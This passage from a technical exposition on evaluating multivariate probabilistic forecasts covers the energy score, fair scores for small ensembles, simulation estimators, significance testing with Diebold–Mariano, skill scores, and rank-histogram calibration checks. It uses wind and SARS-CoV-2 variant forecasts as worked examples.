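Both terms of the energy score are averages over draws from the forecast. For an ensemble, they become sums over the members. Some parametric forecasts have an exact formula, but the usual method is to draw a large sample and average over it.

### The double sum over members

For members x₁, …, x_M and the outcome y, the score is

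ES = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Suppose the triangle ensemble is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the outcome is (1, 1), a wind towards the north-east. The members' distances from the outcome are 1.414, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.138. The distances within the nine ordered pairs of members add up to 6.828, so the spread term is 6.828/(2 × 9) = 0.379, as before. The energy score is 1.138 − 0.379 = 0.759 metres per second.

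This formula treats the ensemble as a complete probability distribution, with probability 1/M on each member. It is the default in the Python package scoringrules, which is documented in *Energy Score*. For R, scoringutils' *Energy score for multivariate forecasts* describes a function that also accepts unequal weights for the members.

The distance between two members is the same in either direction, so a program needs M distances to the outcome and M(M − 1)/2 between members, or 1,275 in total for an ensemble of 50. Scoring daily forecasts from such an ensemble for 100 stations over a year takes about 47 million distances, which compiled code can compute in roughly a second. The number of pairs grows with the square of M. For the CRPS, sorting the members avoids the double sum, but vectors have no natural order.

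The two terms are worth recording separately, because a score can get worse while the members move closer to the outcome. Lee (2026), in *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion*, used ensembles of 39 members to fill hour-long gaps in measurements of the solar wind, then moved every member into the range of physically possible values. For two simple Gaussian methods, this brought the members closer to the observations on average, but it also drew them together, and the spread term fell by more than the distance term. Their energy scores rose from 2.125 to 2.229 and from 1.935 to 2.035.

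### Why small ensembles score worse

Suppose the M members are independent draws from a distribution F. On average, their mean distance to the outcome equals E‖X − y‖ for any M. But M of the M² pairs in the double sum match a member with itself and have a distance of zero, so the expected average over all pairs is only (1 − 1/M) E‖X − X'‖. The spread term is too small by E‖X − X'‖/(2M) on average, and the score is too large by the same amount:

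expected score of M draws from F = expected score of F + E‖X − X'‖/(2M).

If F is the true distribution, its expected score is ½E‖X − X'‖, and the expected score of an ensemble of M members drawn from F is 1 + 1/M times as large. An ensemble of 8 therefore scores 12.5 per cent worse than F on average, and an ensemble of 50 scores 2 per cent worse.

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived this result for the CRPS in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*. They assume only that the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The effect does not depend on the observations and is smaller when the members lie close together. According to the scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*, the result also holds for every kernel score of this kind, including the energy score.

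Ensemble size can reverse a comparison. An ensemble of 8 members drawn from the true distribution has an expected score 1.125 times the best possible one. If a wrong distribution has an expected score 8 per cent above the best possible, an ensemble of 50 members drawn from it would score about 1.10 times the best and appear to be better.

Ferro and colleagues also show how to estimate the score that an ensemble of M members would have had with K members. The estimate is the ensemble's score minus (K − M)/(2KM) times the mean distance between distinct members. For the triangle, this distance is 1.138, so converting from 3 members to 50 lowers the score from 0.759 to 0.580.

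### The incentive to issue too narrow an ensemble

The missing part of the spread term also affects which ensemble scores best. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considers an outcome drawn from a normal distribution and members drawn from another with the same mean. With the usual CRPS, the best standard deviation for the members is 0.38 times the outcome's for 2 members, 0.63 times for 4 and 0.79 times for 8.

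The same numbers apply to the energy score of a normal vector with any covariance matrix. If the forecast is α times as wide as the truth, the expected score is proportional to

√(1 + α²) − (1 − 1/M) α/√2,

and the best α follows from setting the slope to zero. The percentages in the table compare the expected score of each ensemble with that of the true distribution.

| Members | Excess with the true spread | Best spread (true = 1) | Excess with the best spread |
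|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 41.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 | 32.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.63 | 19.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.79 | 11.1% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.96 | 1.96% |

With 50 members, narrowing the ensemble brings almost no gain. With two or four members the incentive is strong.

### The fair score

Letting K grow without limit in the conversion formula gives an estimate of the score of F itself. The result is the fair energy score, which divides the double sum by the number of pairs of distinct members:

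ES_fair = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

In the example, the spread term becomes 6.828/(2 × 6) = 0.569 and the fair score is 1.138 − 0.569 = 0.569, a quarter less than the usual score of 0.759.

Ferro considers an event with probability 1/4 and an ensemble with a single member, which forecasts either yes or no. If the member is a random draw with the correct probability, its expected Brier score is 3/8. A member that always forecasts no is overconfident, but it has a better expected score of 1/4. This can happen even though the Brier score is proper, because propriety assumes that a forecaster can report any probability, and a single member can express only 0 or 1.

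Ferro explains that no score has the ideal property that a forecaster does best by issuing a random sample. For any belief about the outcome, some fixed choice of members has the lowest expected score, and the forecaster could calculate and issue it. The definition of fairness therefore assumes that the members are random draws from some distribution F. A score is fair if its expected value, averaged over both the members and the outcome, is best when F is the true distribution of the outcome. The fair energy score meets this condition because its expected value is the expected energy score of F, and the energy score is proper.

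A single member has no distinct pairs, so the formula gives 0/0. Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists in that case.

The correction is often modest. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts reported by Ferro, it lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 millimetres per month for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and from 42 to 39 for Météo-France, and the ranking stayed the same. The standard errors were 8.8 and 6.5, so the correction was much smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of cases.

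It matters more when a machine-learning model is trained on the score, because memory limits the number of members in training. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to issue ensembles of hourly weather forecasts for stations in the French Alps, minimizing the fair energy score of each station's time series. By the calculation above, if the outcomes were normal, training on the usual score with two members would push a model towards about 38 per cent of the correct spread.

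The fair score can look strange for a single case. Suppose 49 of 50 members coincide with the outcome and the last is 100 metres per second away. The mean distance to the outcome and the fair spread term are both 2 metres per second, so the fair score is 0, the same as for 50 perfect members. The usual score is 0.04 metres per second.

### When the fair score misleads

The correction assumes that the members behave like independent random draws. Some forecasters instead place them deliberately. In one dimension, with the members sorted as x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍M₎, the usual CRPS equals

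(2/M) Σᵢ (1{y ≤ x₍ᵢ₎} − (i − ½)/M)(x₍ᵢ₎ − y).

The expected value of term i is lowest when the outcome has probability (i − ½)/M of lying below x₍ᵢ₎. Ferro cites Bröcker's 2012 proof that these quantiles are the best members under the usual CRPS. An ensemble of two is therefore best placed at the quartiles, which are ±0.674 if the outcome is standard normal. The expected scores of these two members compare with those of random draws as follows.

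| Forecast | Usual CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Two random draws from the true distribution | 0.846 | 0.564 |
| Two members at the quartiles | 0.636 | 0.298 |
| The true distribution itself | 0.564 | 0.564 |

The fair score rates the two quartiles as far better than the true distribution, which a proper score of a probability forecast cannot do. A forecaster could exploit this further with members at −100 and 100, which give a fair CRPS of zero for every outcome between them. Similarly, for vectors, the members (−100, 0) and (100, 0) have a fair energy score of only 0.125 when the outcome is (5, 5).

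Dependence between members also distorts the fair score. Suppose every member of an ensemble has the correct normal distribution for a single quantity, but any two members have correlation c because they share part of their random error. Distances between members are then smaller on average than between independent draws, and the expected fair score is 2 − √(1 − c) times that of the true distribution. At c = 0.2 the ensemble appears 10.6 per cent worse, however many members it has. Negative dependence makes the score better instead. If a forecaster draws one member of a two-member ensemble from the correct distribution and makes the other its mirror image about the mean, the expected fair score is 41 per cent better than that of the true distribution.

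Ferro proves that no single useful score is fair for every form of dependence among ensemble members. Estimating the dependence from the ensemble under test and correcting for it does not give a fair score either. He still thinks that treating the members as independent draws is a good approximation for many weather ensembles, even when the forecasting centre chooses the starting conditions systematically, because the atmosphere model is chaotic.

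The usual score is better for judging an ensemble exactly as its users receive it. If they read the share of members above a threshold as a probability, errors from having few members affect them. The developers of scoringrules give this reason for making the usual score the default. An ECMWF presentation, *ensemble verification and extreme events*, notes that an ensemble may score well at its current size even if it would give bad probabilities with more members, and recommends fair scores for ranking ensembles.

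*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends a correction for comparing ensembles of different sizes and for studying the distribution behind an ensemble. Ferro suggests choosing between the corrected and usual scores according to the intended use. A verifier can easily report both, since the corrected, or fair, score is the usual score minus 1/(2M) times the mean distance between distinct members.

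### Simulation for parametric forecasts

A parametric forecast has no members, so the verifier usually draws N random vectors from it and scores them as an ensemble. Because the draws are random, the fair formula is the right one. The usual formula would add E‖X − X'‖/(2N) to every score. For two independent normal components with standard deviation 3 and 1,000 draws, this is 0.0027, or 0.1 per cent of the expected score. This bias is small, but unlike random error it does not average out over many cases.

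With 1,000 draws, the full double sum needs about half a million distances. A cheaper estimator uses only successive pairs:

ES ≈ (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2(N − 1))) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁‖,

where the second sum runs from 1 to N − 1. Gneiting, Stanberry and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities*, introduced an estimator of this kind, and *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) uses the formula above.

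*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* describes two further options. One pairs each draw in the first half of the sample with a draw in the second half. The other pairs every draw with the next K draws, which uses more pairs than the successive-pair method but fewer than the full sum. The printed formulas for both have the wrong constants. The split-half sum has N/2 terms, so its divisor should be N/2, but the paper divides by 2N, which gives a quarter of the correct value.

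The table gives the standard error of a single forecast's score when it is estimated from 1,000 draws. The forecast has two independent normal components with standard deviation 3, and the outcome is at its centre, where the exact score is 1.101.

| Pairs in the spread term | Distances to calculate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First half with second half | 1,500 | 0.050 |
| Successive draws | 1,999 | 0.039 |
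| Each draw with the next 10 | 11,000 | 0.024 |
| All pairs | 500,500 | 0.022 |

Using all pairs wastes computation here, because successive pairs reach the same accuracy with about 3,150 draws and 6,300 distances. The full sum makes sense when the draws take a lot of computation to generate. In every row, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it requires four times as many draws.

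The estimators that need less computation depend on the order of the draws. In the triangle, the order (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) gives a score of 0.535, while the order (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) gives 0.638. The average over all orders is the fair score, 0.569.

If the draws are independent, their order is random and does not bias the score. But many Bayesian models produce their draws with Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the previous one and tends to lie close to it. The distances between successive draws are then too small, which makes the score too high. Shuffling the draws or using all pairs removes most of this error. *Bayesian score calibration for approximate models* (2022) notes that simulation gives unbiased scores if the draws come exactly from the forecast. With draws from a Markov chain, the error is only guaranteed to disappear as the sample grows.

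When comparing two forecasts, reusing the same random numbers for both makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, compared several models that forecast five weather variables at Korean stations. For each station, starting time and lead time, they turned the same standard normal numbers into draws from every model's forecast. If those numbers make one model's estimated score too high, they tend to do the same for the others, so much of the error cancels in the difference. They used two independent batches of draws, one for X and one for X', which also gives an unbiased estimate of the score.

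### Exact formulas for the normal distribution

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* recommends exact or numerical formulas over simulation wherever they exist, because they are usually faster and more precise. The one-dimensional normal distribution has the closed formula for the CRPS. A vector forecast has one if its d components are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, derive both of the necessary averages. If the outcome lies at distance r from the forecast mean,

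E‖X − y‖ = σ√2 · g · ₁F₁(−½; d/2; −r²/(2σ²)) and ½E‖X − X'‖ = σ g,

where g = Γ((d + 1)/2)/Γ(d/2). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ₁F₁ is the confluent hypergeometric function, available in most scientific software.

Suppose the forecast wind has mean (4, 1) and a standard deviation of 3 in each component, and the outcome is (1, 5). The distance r from the forecast mean to the outcome is 5, and the mean distance from a random draw of the forecast to the outcome is 6.004. Subtracting the spread term, 2.659, gives an energy score of 3.345. A point forecast of (4, 1) would have scored 5.

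Pinson and Tastu state that no closed form exists for normal forecasts in general. But there is no need for simulation, because the mean length of any normal vector V is a single integral,

E‖V‖ = (1/(2√π)) ∫₀^∞ [1 − Πᵢ (1 + 2tλᵢ)^(−1/2) exp(−t mᵢ²/(1 + 2tλᵢ))] t^(−3/2) dt.

The λᵢ are the variances of V along the principal axes of its distribution, and the mᵢ are the components of its mean along the same axes. The formula comes from writing a square root as an integral of exponentials, whose averages are known for normal variables. The mean distance to the outcome uses V = X − y, which has mean μ − y and the forecast's covariance matrix. The spread term uses V = X − X', which has mean zero and twice that covariance matrix. A standard numerical routine calculates each integral quickly, with no sampling error.

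Finding the principal axes and preparing to sample from a normal distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix both take time proportional to d³. Pinson and Tastu report a wind-power application with 645 components and 8,760 hourly forecasts. With only ten draws per forecast, calculating the average score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores. Ten draws require 55 distances per forecast, even when every pair is used, so generating the draws must have taken nearly all of that time.

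Other parametric families generally still need simulation. One example is Baran and Möller's distribution for wind speed and temperature, which is cut off at zero wind speed.

### The √2 relation

If a normal forecast with mean μ is correct, the difference between two independent draws Y and Y' is √2 times as wide as Y − μ, as noted earlier. The expected energy score is therefore

½E‖Y − Y'‖ = (√2/2) E‖Y − μ‖ = E‖Y − μ‖/√2.

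This is 0.707 times the expected Euclidean error of μ, the best point forecast.

Pinson and Tastu's formulas agree with this. For example, if two components with standard deviation 3 are perfectly correlated, the expected energy score is 2.394 and the expected Euclidean error is 3.385. The relation also holds for averages over cases with different covariance matrices, so one can test a program by simulating outcomes from known normal forecasts, scoring the forecasts, and checking that the ratio of the average energy score to the average Euclidean error is close to 0.707.

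When the M members of an ensemble and the outcome all come from the same normal distribution, the usual energy score is on average 1 + 1/M times that of the true distribution, and the Euclidean error of the ensemble mean is on average √(1 + 1/M) times that of the distribution's mean μ. The ratio of the average energy score to the average Euclidean error is therefore √((1 + 1/M)/2), which is 0.75 for 8 members and 0.714 for 50, slightly higher than the 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for the true distribution.

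With real forecasts, a ratio well above 0.707 can be a sign of a wrong spread. If the outcomes are normal and the forecast has the right centre, the ratio is 0.764 when the forecast has half the correct standard deviation and 0.822 when it has twice the correct one. The comparison is not a general test of quality, because the ratio under a perfect forecast depends on the distribution. It is 0.589 for the three equally likely winds of the triangle and 0.75 for a single quantity with a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution.

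## How is a difference in average score tested, and what else should be checked?

The energy score of a single case depends heavily on luck, so verifiers average the scores over many cases and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. The comparison is fair only if both forecasters predicted the same cases. Otherwise, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, the averages reflect both the forecasters' skill and how predictable the weather was.

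Suppose the two wind components vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second in a calm month and 3 in a stormy one. A forecaster who issues the true distribution expects an energy score of 1.33 in the calm month and 2.66 in the stormy month. A forecaster who doubles the correct spread in the calm month expects 1.55, and so looks far better than a colleague who issues the true distribution in the stormy month.

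The best model may also depend on the lead time. Astfalck, Bertolacci and Cripps (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts for maritime engineering operations*, scored wind forecasts for a gas vessel off north-western Australia separately for each lead time up to 48 hours. The crew needs the current wind to operate the thrusters and a two-day forecast to plan the offloading of gas.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

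When two forecasters are scored on the same cases, one will come out ahead, if only by luck. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The usual way to judge such a gap is the test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works with any score, including the energy score, and can be used without knowing how the forecasts were made.

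For each case t, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's:

d_t = S(F_t, y_t) − S(G_t, y_t).

Let d̄ be the mean of the n differences. If the two forecasters are equally good, the expected difference is zero, and the test measures how far d̄ is from zero relative to its standard error.

The standard error has to allow for correlation between cases. A two-day forecast issued on Monday and another issued on Tuesday both miss whatever unexpected weather develops between Tuesday and Wednesday, so their errors tend to be related. For forecasts h steps ahead, a common estimate uses the correlation between cases up to h − 1 steps apart, as in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026):

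V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1}), where γ_k = (1/n) Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t−k} − d̄).

The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n).

In large samples, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution if the forecasters are equally good, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Suppose forecasters A and B issue two-day forecasts on ten successive days, with these energy scores in metres per second.

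| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.54 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.20 |

The squared deviations of the differences from 0.20 add up to 0.82, so γ₀ = 0.082. The products of deviations on neighbouring days add up to 0.30, so γ₁ = 0.030. Since h = 2, V = 0.082 + 2 × 0.030 = 0.142. The standard error is √(0.142/10) = 0.119, and the statistic is 0.20/0.119 = 1.68, which is not significant. If the test had ignored the correlation between days, the statistic would have been 2.21 and B would have appeared significantly better.

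Positive correlation of this kind is typical of economic forecasts, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026).

With so few cases, the normal distribution also gives too low a critical value. A widely used correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997, multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Here the factor is 0.849, and the corrected statistic of 1.42 is well below the critical value of 2.26.

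Small details of the variance estimate matter too. The Python package in *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) at first divided each γ_k by n − k instead of n. The mistake did not affect one-step forecasts, and the developers found it only when they compared their results for longer horizons with those of an established R function.

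The example also shows a second benefit of scoring both forecasters on the same cases. Both score badly on the difficult days, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. The variance of the differences is 0.082, whereas the variances of the two sets of scores add up to 0.559. Ignoring the correlation between days, measuring the gap as precisely with forecasts for unrelated days would take about seven times as many cases.

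### When the test can mislead

The test assumes that the differences have a constant mean and variance, and a correlation that depends only on the time between cases. Diebold argues that this is often a good approximation, partly because trends that affect both forecasters cancel in the differences. He recommends plotting the differences and checking them for trends and breaks. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) checks them with a standard test for stationarity before comparing scores.

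If the mean difference varies over time, for example because one forecaster is better in winter and the other in summer, this inflates the variance estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that in large samples the test then never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and may also miss real differences. They propose a modified statistic.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020) note that in small samples the original test can reject far too often, so that differences due to chance are mistaken for superior skill.

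Rare events cause a more serious problem. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies interval forecasts, using a score that penalises width and adds a penalty for each miss, when the outcome falls outside the interval. As long as there are no misses, the narrower interval always scores better, and the score differences vary so little that the test statistic is very large. If each case has a 1 per cent chance of a miss, there is a 37 per cent chance of no miss in 100 cases, and the test can then favour the narrower interval even if it is not better. The same could happen with energy scores if one forecaster is slightly better on ordinary days and much worse in storms, and the test period has no storm.

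Most wind studies cover many stations, whose scores on the same day are related. Treating every station and day as a separate case would make the standard error much too small. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) therefore applies the test to one pair of scores per day. Buchner, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors*, instead test each of 60 German stations separately. If the forecasts were equally good, about three of the 60 tests would still be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. To limit the expected share of false findings, the study uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 2 × 0.05/60 and so on.

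A significant result is evidence about the two sets of forecasts, not about the models that produced them. Diebold complains that economists have often used the test to choose between models, a task for which he thinks full-sample methods are better. If the ensembles differ in size, the verifier also has to choose between the usual and fair scores before testing. Some simulation studies instead use the test statistic to measure how clearly a score separates a correct forecast from a wrong one.

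### Skill scores

An average energy score of 1.54 metres per second is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the cases were. A skill score expresses it relative to a reference forecast:

skill = (S_ref − S) / (S_ref − S_opt),

where S, S_ref and S_opt are the average scores of the forecaster, the reference and an ideal forecast. The ideal forecast names the outcome with certainty, so its energy score is zero and the formula becomes 1 − S/S_ref. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as the reference and a negative value is worse. In the example, B has a skill of 1 − 1.54/1.74 = 0.11 relative to A. The usual reference is climatology, the distribution of past observations for the place and season.

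Gneiting and Raftery point out that such a skill score is generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. This is because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. An error lowers the skill score more when the reference does well, so the forecaster gains by favouring outcomes that are likely under the reference forecast.

Suppose the only possible outcomes are calm and a wind of 10 metres per second towards the north-east. Climatology gives the wind a probability of 20 per cent, so its energy score is 6.4 if the wind blows and 0.4 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50 per cent and reports that probability scores 2.5 in either case. The skill is then 0.61 if the wind blows and −5.25 if it does not, so the forecaster's expected skill is −2.32. Reporting a probability of 1/17, about 6 per cent, would raise the expected skill to 0.26, the highest possible,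 but would worsen the expected energy score from 2.5 to 4.4.

The incentive weakens as the number of cases grows, because the reference's average score then hardly depends on any single outcome. Allan Murphy proved this in 1973 for the skill score based on the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery think similar arguments may apply to other scores, and they reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is exactly proper.

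On one fixed set of cases, a skill score ranks forecasters in the same order as their average scores do, because all are compared with the same reference. Averaging skill scores over many small batches, such as single days, can change that order. A verifier can avoid this by averaging the scores over all cases before dividing once by the reference's average score.

### What an average energy score hides

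Two forecasters with the same average score may have very different scores in individual cases. Astfalck and colleagues suggest also reporting how often one forecaster beats the other. In the example, B wins on seven days out of ten.

An average score also does not show why a forecast did poorly, because errors in the centre, the spread or the dependence between components can produce the same energy score. It does not establish whether the forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree statistically with outcomes. If a calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent of them happen. Verifiers therefore check calibration as well as the score. Calibration alone is not enough, because climatology is calibrated but often too vague to be useful.

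### The multivariate rank histogram

For a single quantity, the standard check is the rank histogram. In each case, the verifier sorts the M ensemble members together with the outcome and records the outcome's position, from 1 to M + 1. If the outcome behaves like another member, every position is equally likely, and the histogram over many cases is flat. A U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, because the outcome falls outside it too often. A hump in the middle indicates that the ensemble is too wide, and a slope indicates a bias.

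Vectors have no natural order, so one has to reduce each vector to a number first. Gneiting, Stanberry and colleagues proposed the following method in 2008:

1. Pool the outcome with the M members.
2. Give each vector in the pool a pre-rank, which is the number of vectors in the pool, itself included, that are no larger in any component.
3. Sort the pre-ranks and record the position of the outcome's, breaking ties at random.
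4. Repeat for all cases and draw the histogram of the positions.

For the triangle ensemble (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the outcome (2, 0), the members have pre-ranks 1, 2 and 2. The outcome has pre-rank 3, because (0, 0), (1, 0) and the outcome itself are no larger than it in either component. Its rank is therefore 4, the highest possible. If the outcome is (0.5, 0.5) instead, its pre-rank is 2, the same as two of the members, so its rank is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability.

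This method fails when the vectors have many components. In *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz simulated 19-member ensembles with half or twice the correct standard deviation. With 15 components, the histograms looked almost flat in both cases.

The cause is the random tie-breaking. With 15 independent components, the chance that one vector is no larger than another in all of them is 1 in 32,768. A pool of 20 vectors has 380 ordered pairs, so in about 99 of 100 cases no two vectors are comparable. Every vector then has pre-rank 1, and the tie-breaking sets the outcome's position at random.

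### The reliability index

The reliability index summarises how uneven a histogram is. With K bins and a share f_m of the cases in bin m, it is

RI = Σ |f_m − 1/K|.

A flat histogram has an index of 0. With four bins and shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the index is 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.30.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast rarely has an index of 0, because its histogram is uneven by chance. With 17 bins and 944 independent cases, the expected index of such a forecast is about 0.10, and with 56,640 cases it is about 0.013. An index from one station is therefore not comparable with an index pooled from 60 stations. The index also discards the shape of the histogram, so it cannot distinguish a bias from a wrong spread.

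### Other ways of ranking vectors

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues proposed two other pre-ranks that still work with many components. The average rank is the mean of a vector's ranks in the separate components. Band depth measures how central a vector is in the pool, averaged over the components. An older method, the minimum spanning tree, uses the length of the shortest network that connects all the other vectors in the pool. This network is shorter when the vector left out is an outlier. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) also describes a pre-rank based on the energy score each vector would get if it were the outcome.

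| Pre-rank | Ensemble too narrow | Ensemble too wide | Biased ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | U shape | Hump | Slope |
| Band depth | Too many low ranks | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks |
| Minimum spanning tree | Too many low ranks | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks |
| Energy score | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks | Too many high ranks |

The last three pre-ranks measure only how far out a vector lies, so their histograms do not distinguish a narrow ensemble from a biased one. The average rank does, but its histogram is U-shaped both when the ensemble is narrow and when the components of the outcome move together more strongly than those of the members. In the second case, the outcome is more often high or low in all components at once, so its average rank is more often extreme. Rank histograms for the separate components can distinguish the two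 cases, since they are flat if only the dependence is wrong.

Allen and colleagues recommend simpler pre-ranks that each measure one property of a vector, such as the mean of its components, their variance, or how similar neighbouring components are. They also advise putting the components on a common scale first.

### A check based on the energy score's own distribution

*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) uses a proper score to reduce each case to one number, then compares the observed score with the scores the forecast implied. With the energy score, this requires only draws from the forecast.

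One version uses averages. If a forecast is correct, its expected energy score equals its spread term. The verifier therefore subtracts the spread term from the score in each case and tests whether the mean difference is zero, using a standard error that allows for correlated cases. The calculation is the same as in the Diebold–Mariano test, with the spread term in place of the second forecaster's score. For an ensemble, both the score and the spread term should be computed with the fair formulas.

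Comparing a forecast's average energy score with its spread term can reveal errors that hardly affect the average score. Suppose the outcomes are normal and the forecast has the correct centre but half the correct variance. Its expected energy score is only 2.5 per cent worse than that of the true distribution, but 45 per cent above its spread term.

The other version uses the whole distribution of scores. For each forecast, the verifier calculates the energy score that each draw would have received if it had been the outcome, and records the share of draws that score no higher than the actual outcome. The spread term doesn't depend on the outcome, so the verifier only needs to compare mean distances to the ensemble. For the triangle and the outcome (2, 0), the members' mean distances are 0.667, 0.805 and 0.805, all below the outcome's 1.745, so the share is 1.

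If the forecasts are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Overconfident forecasts produce too many shares near 1. If a forecast gives two independent normal components half their correct variance, 32 per cent of the shares exceed 0.9, instead of 10 per cent.

Buchner and colleagues applied this check to seven models for wind vectors 24 hours ahead, on 944 days at the 60 stations. A neural network had the best average energy score, 1.081, but the worst reliability index, 0.136. A model based on vine copulas, which build a joint distribution from two-variable pieces, had an energy score of 1.114 and a reliability index of 0.019, close to the 0.013 expected by chance if all cases were independent.

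The neural network's histogram had far too many cases in the last bin, so the wind was too often further from the forecast than the forecast implied. An increasing histogram indicates overconfidence by Buchner and colleagues' own formula, although they write that a decreasing one does. The network was therefore probably overconfident, and post-processing its spread might lower its energy score further.

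### The Variant Nowcast Hub

Epidemiologists also forecast vectors. The SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, a collaborative project that began in 2024, collects predictions of the shares of up to ten groups of coronavirus variants in the 50 US states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Every Wednesday, modellers submit estimates for each day from 31 days earlier to 10 days ahead. They estimate past days too, which is called nowcasting, because laboratories often take two weeks or more to report a sample's genetic sequence.

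MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, used the Hub's framework to compare 12 models and a baseline on 106 past weekly dates between August 2022 and August 2024. They treated the sequences reported within 91 days as the outcome.

The true shares are unknown because laboratories sequence only a sample of cases, so the energy score compares counts rather than shares. For each day and state, MacArthur and colleagues took 100 draws of the shares from a model. From each draw they simulated 100 sets of variant counts, each set summing to the number of sequences that laboratories eventually reported. The energy score compares these 10,000 vectors with the vector of observed counts. They also used a separate Brier score to evaluate the average predicted shares as a point forecast.

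Their printed formula defines the distance between two vectors as a sum of squares, without the square root. Taken literally, this is the case β = 2, in which the score does not depend on the forecast's spread. The missing square root is probably a misprint, because in their example for Georgia the energy score distinguished between two models with similar average predictions and different spreads.

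The baseline assumes the same trend in every state. The 12 other models let the trends differ between states but pull them towards a common average, which helps in states with few data. These models differ in whether the trend is linear or cubic, how the trends of different variants may vary between states, and whether the counts can vary more than they would from sampling alone (overdispersion).

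| Model | Mean energy score | Median energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.739 | 1.257 | 0.268 |
| Linear, equal variances | 2.275 | 1.203 | 0.263 |
| Linear, equal variances, overdispersion | 2.194 | 1.210 | 0.261 |
| Linear, correlated variants | 2.277 | 1.199 | 0.262 |
| Cubic, equal variances | 3.046 | 1.314 | 0.275 |
| Cubic, correlated variants, overdispersion | 1.998 | 1.205 | 0.264 |

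Eleven of the 12 models beat the baseline on every measure. The most complex model had the best mean energy score, 27 per cent below the baseline, but simpler linear models had the best median energy score and the best Brier score. The improvement over the baseline was largest in states with many sequences.

MacArthur and colleagues attribute the gap between mean and median to a few very difficult cases. The use of counts probably also contributes, because the energy score grows with the number of sequences even for a perfect forecast. If two variants are equally common and the forecaster knows it, the expected score is about 1.3 with ten sequences and 4.0 with 100. The mean therefore gives extra weight to large states and to 2022, when US laboratories reported about 2,900 sequences a day, compared with 265 in 2024. The paper also calculates each model's score relative to the baseline within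 each state, which reduces this effect.

The paper does not test whether the differences between models are significant. A Diebold–Mariano test would have far fewer independent cases than there are scores, because each submission covers 42 days, so six successive submissions predict the same day, and the states share one epidemic. Using one average difference per week would give 106 cases, and the variance estimate would need to allow for correlation over at least five weeks.

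## What do the scores show when ensembles and parametric forecasts of wind are compared?

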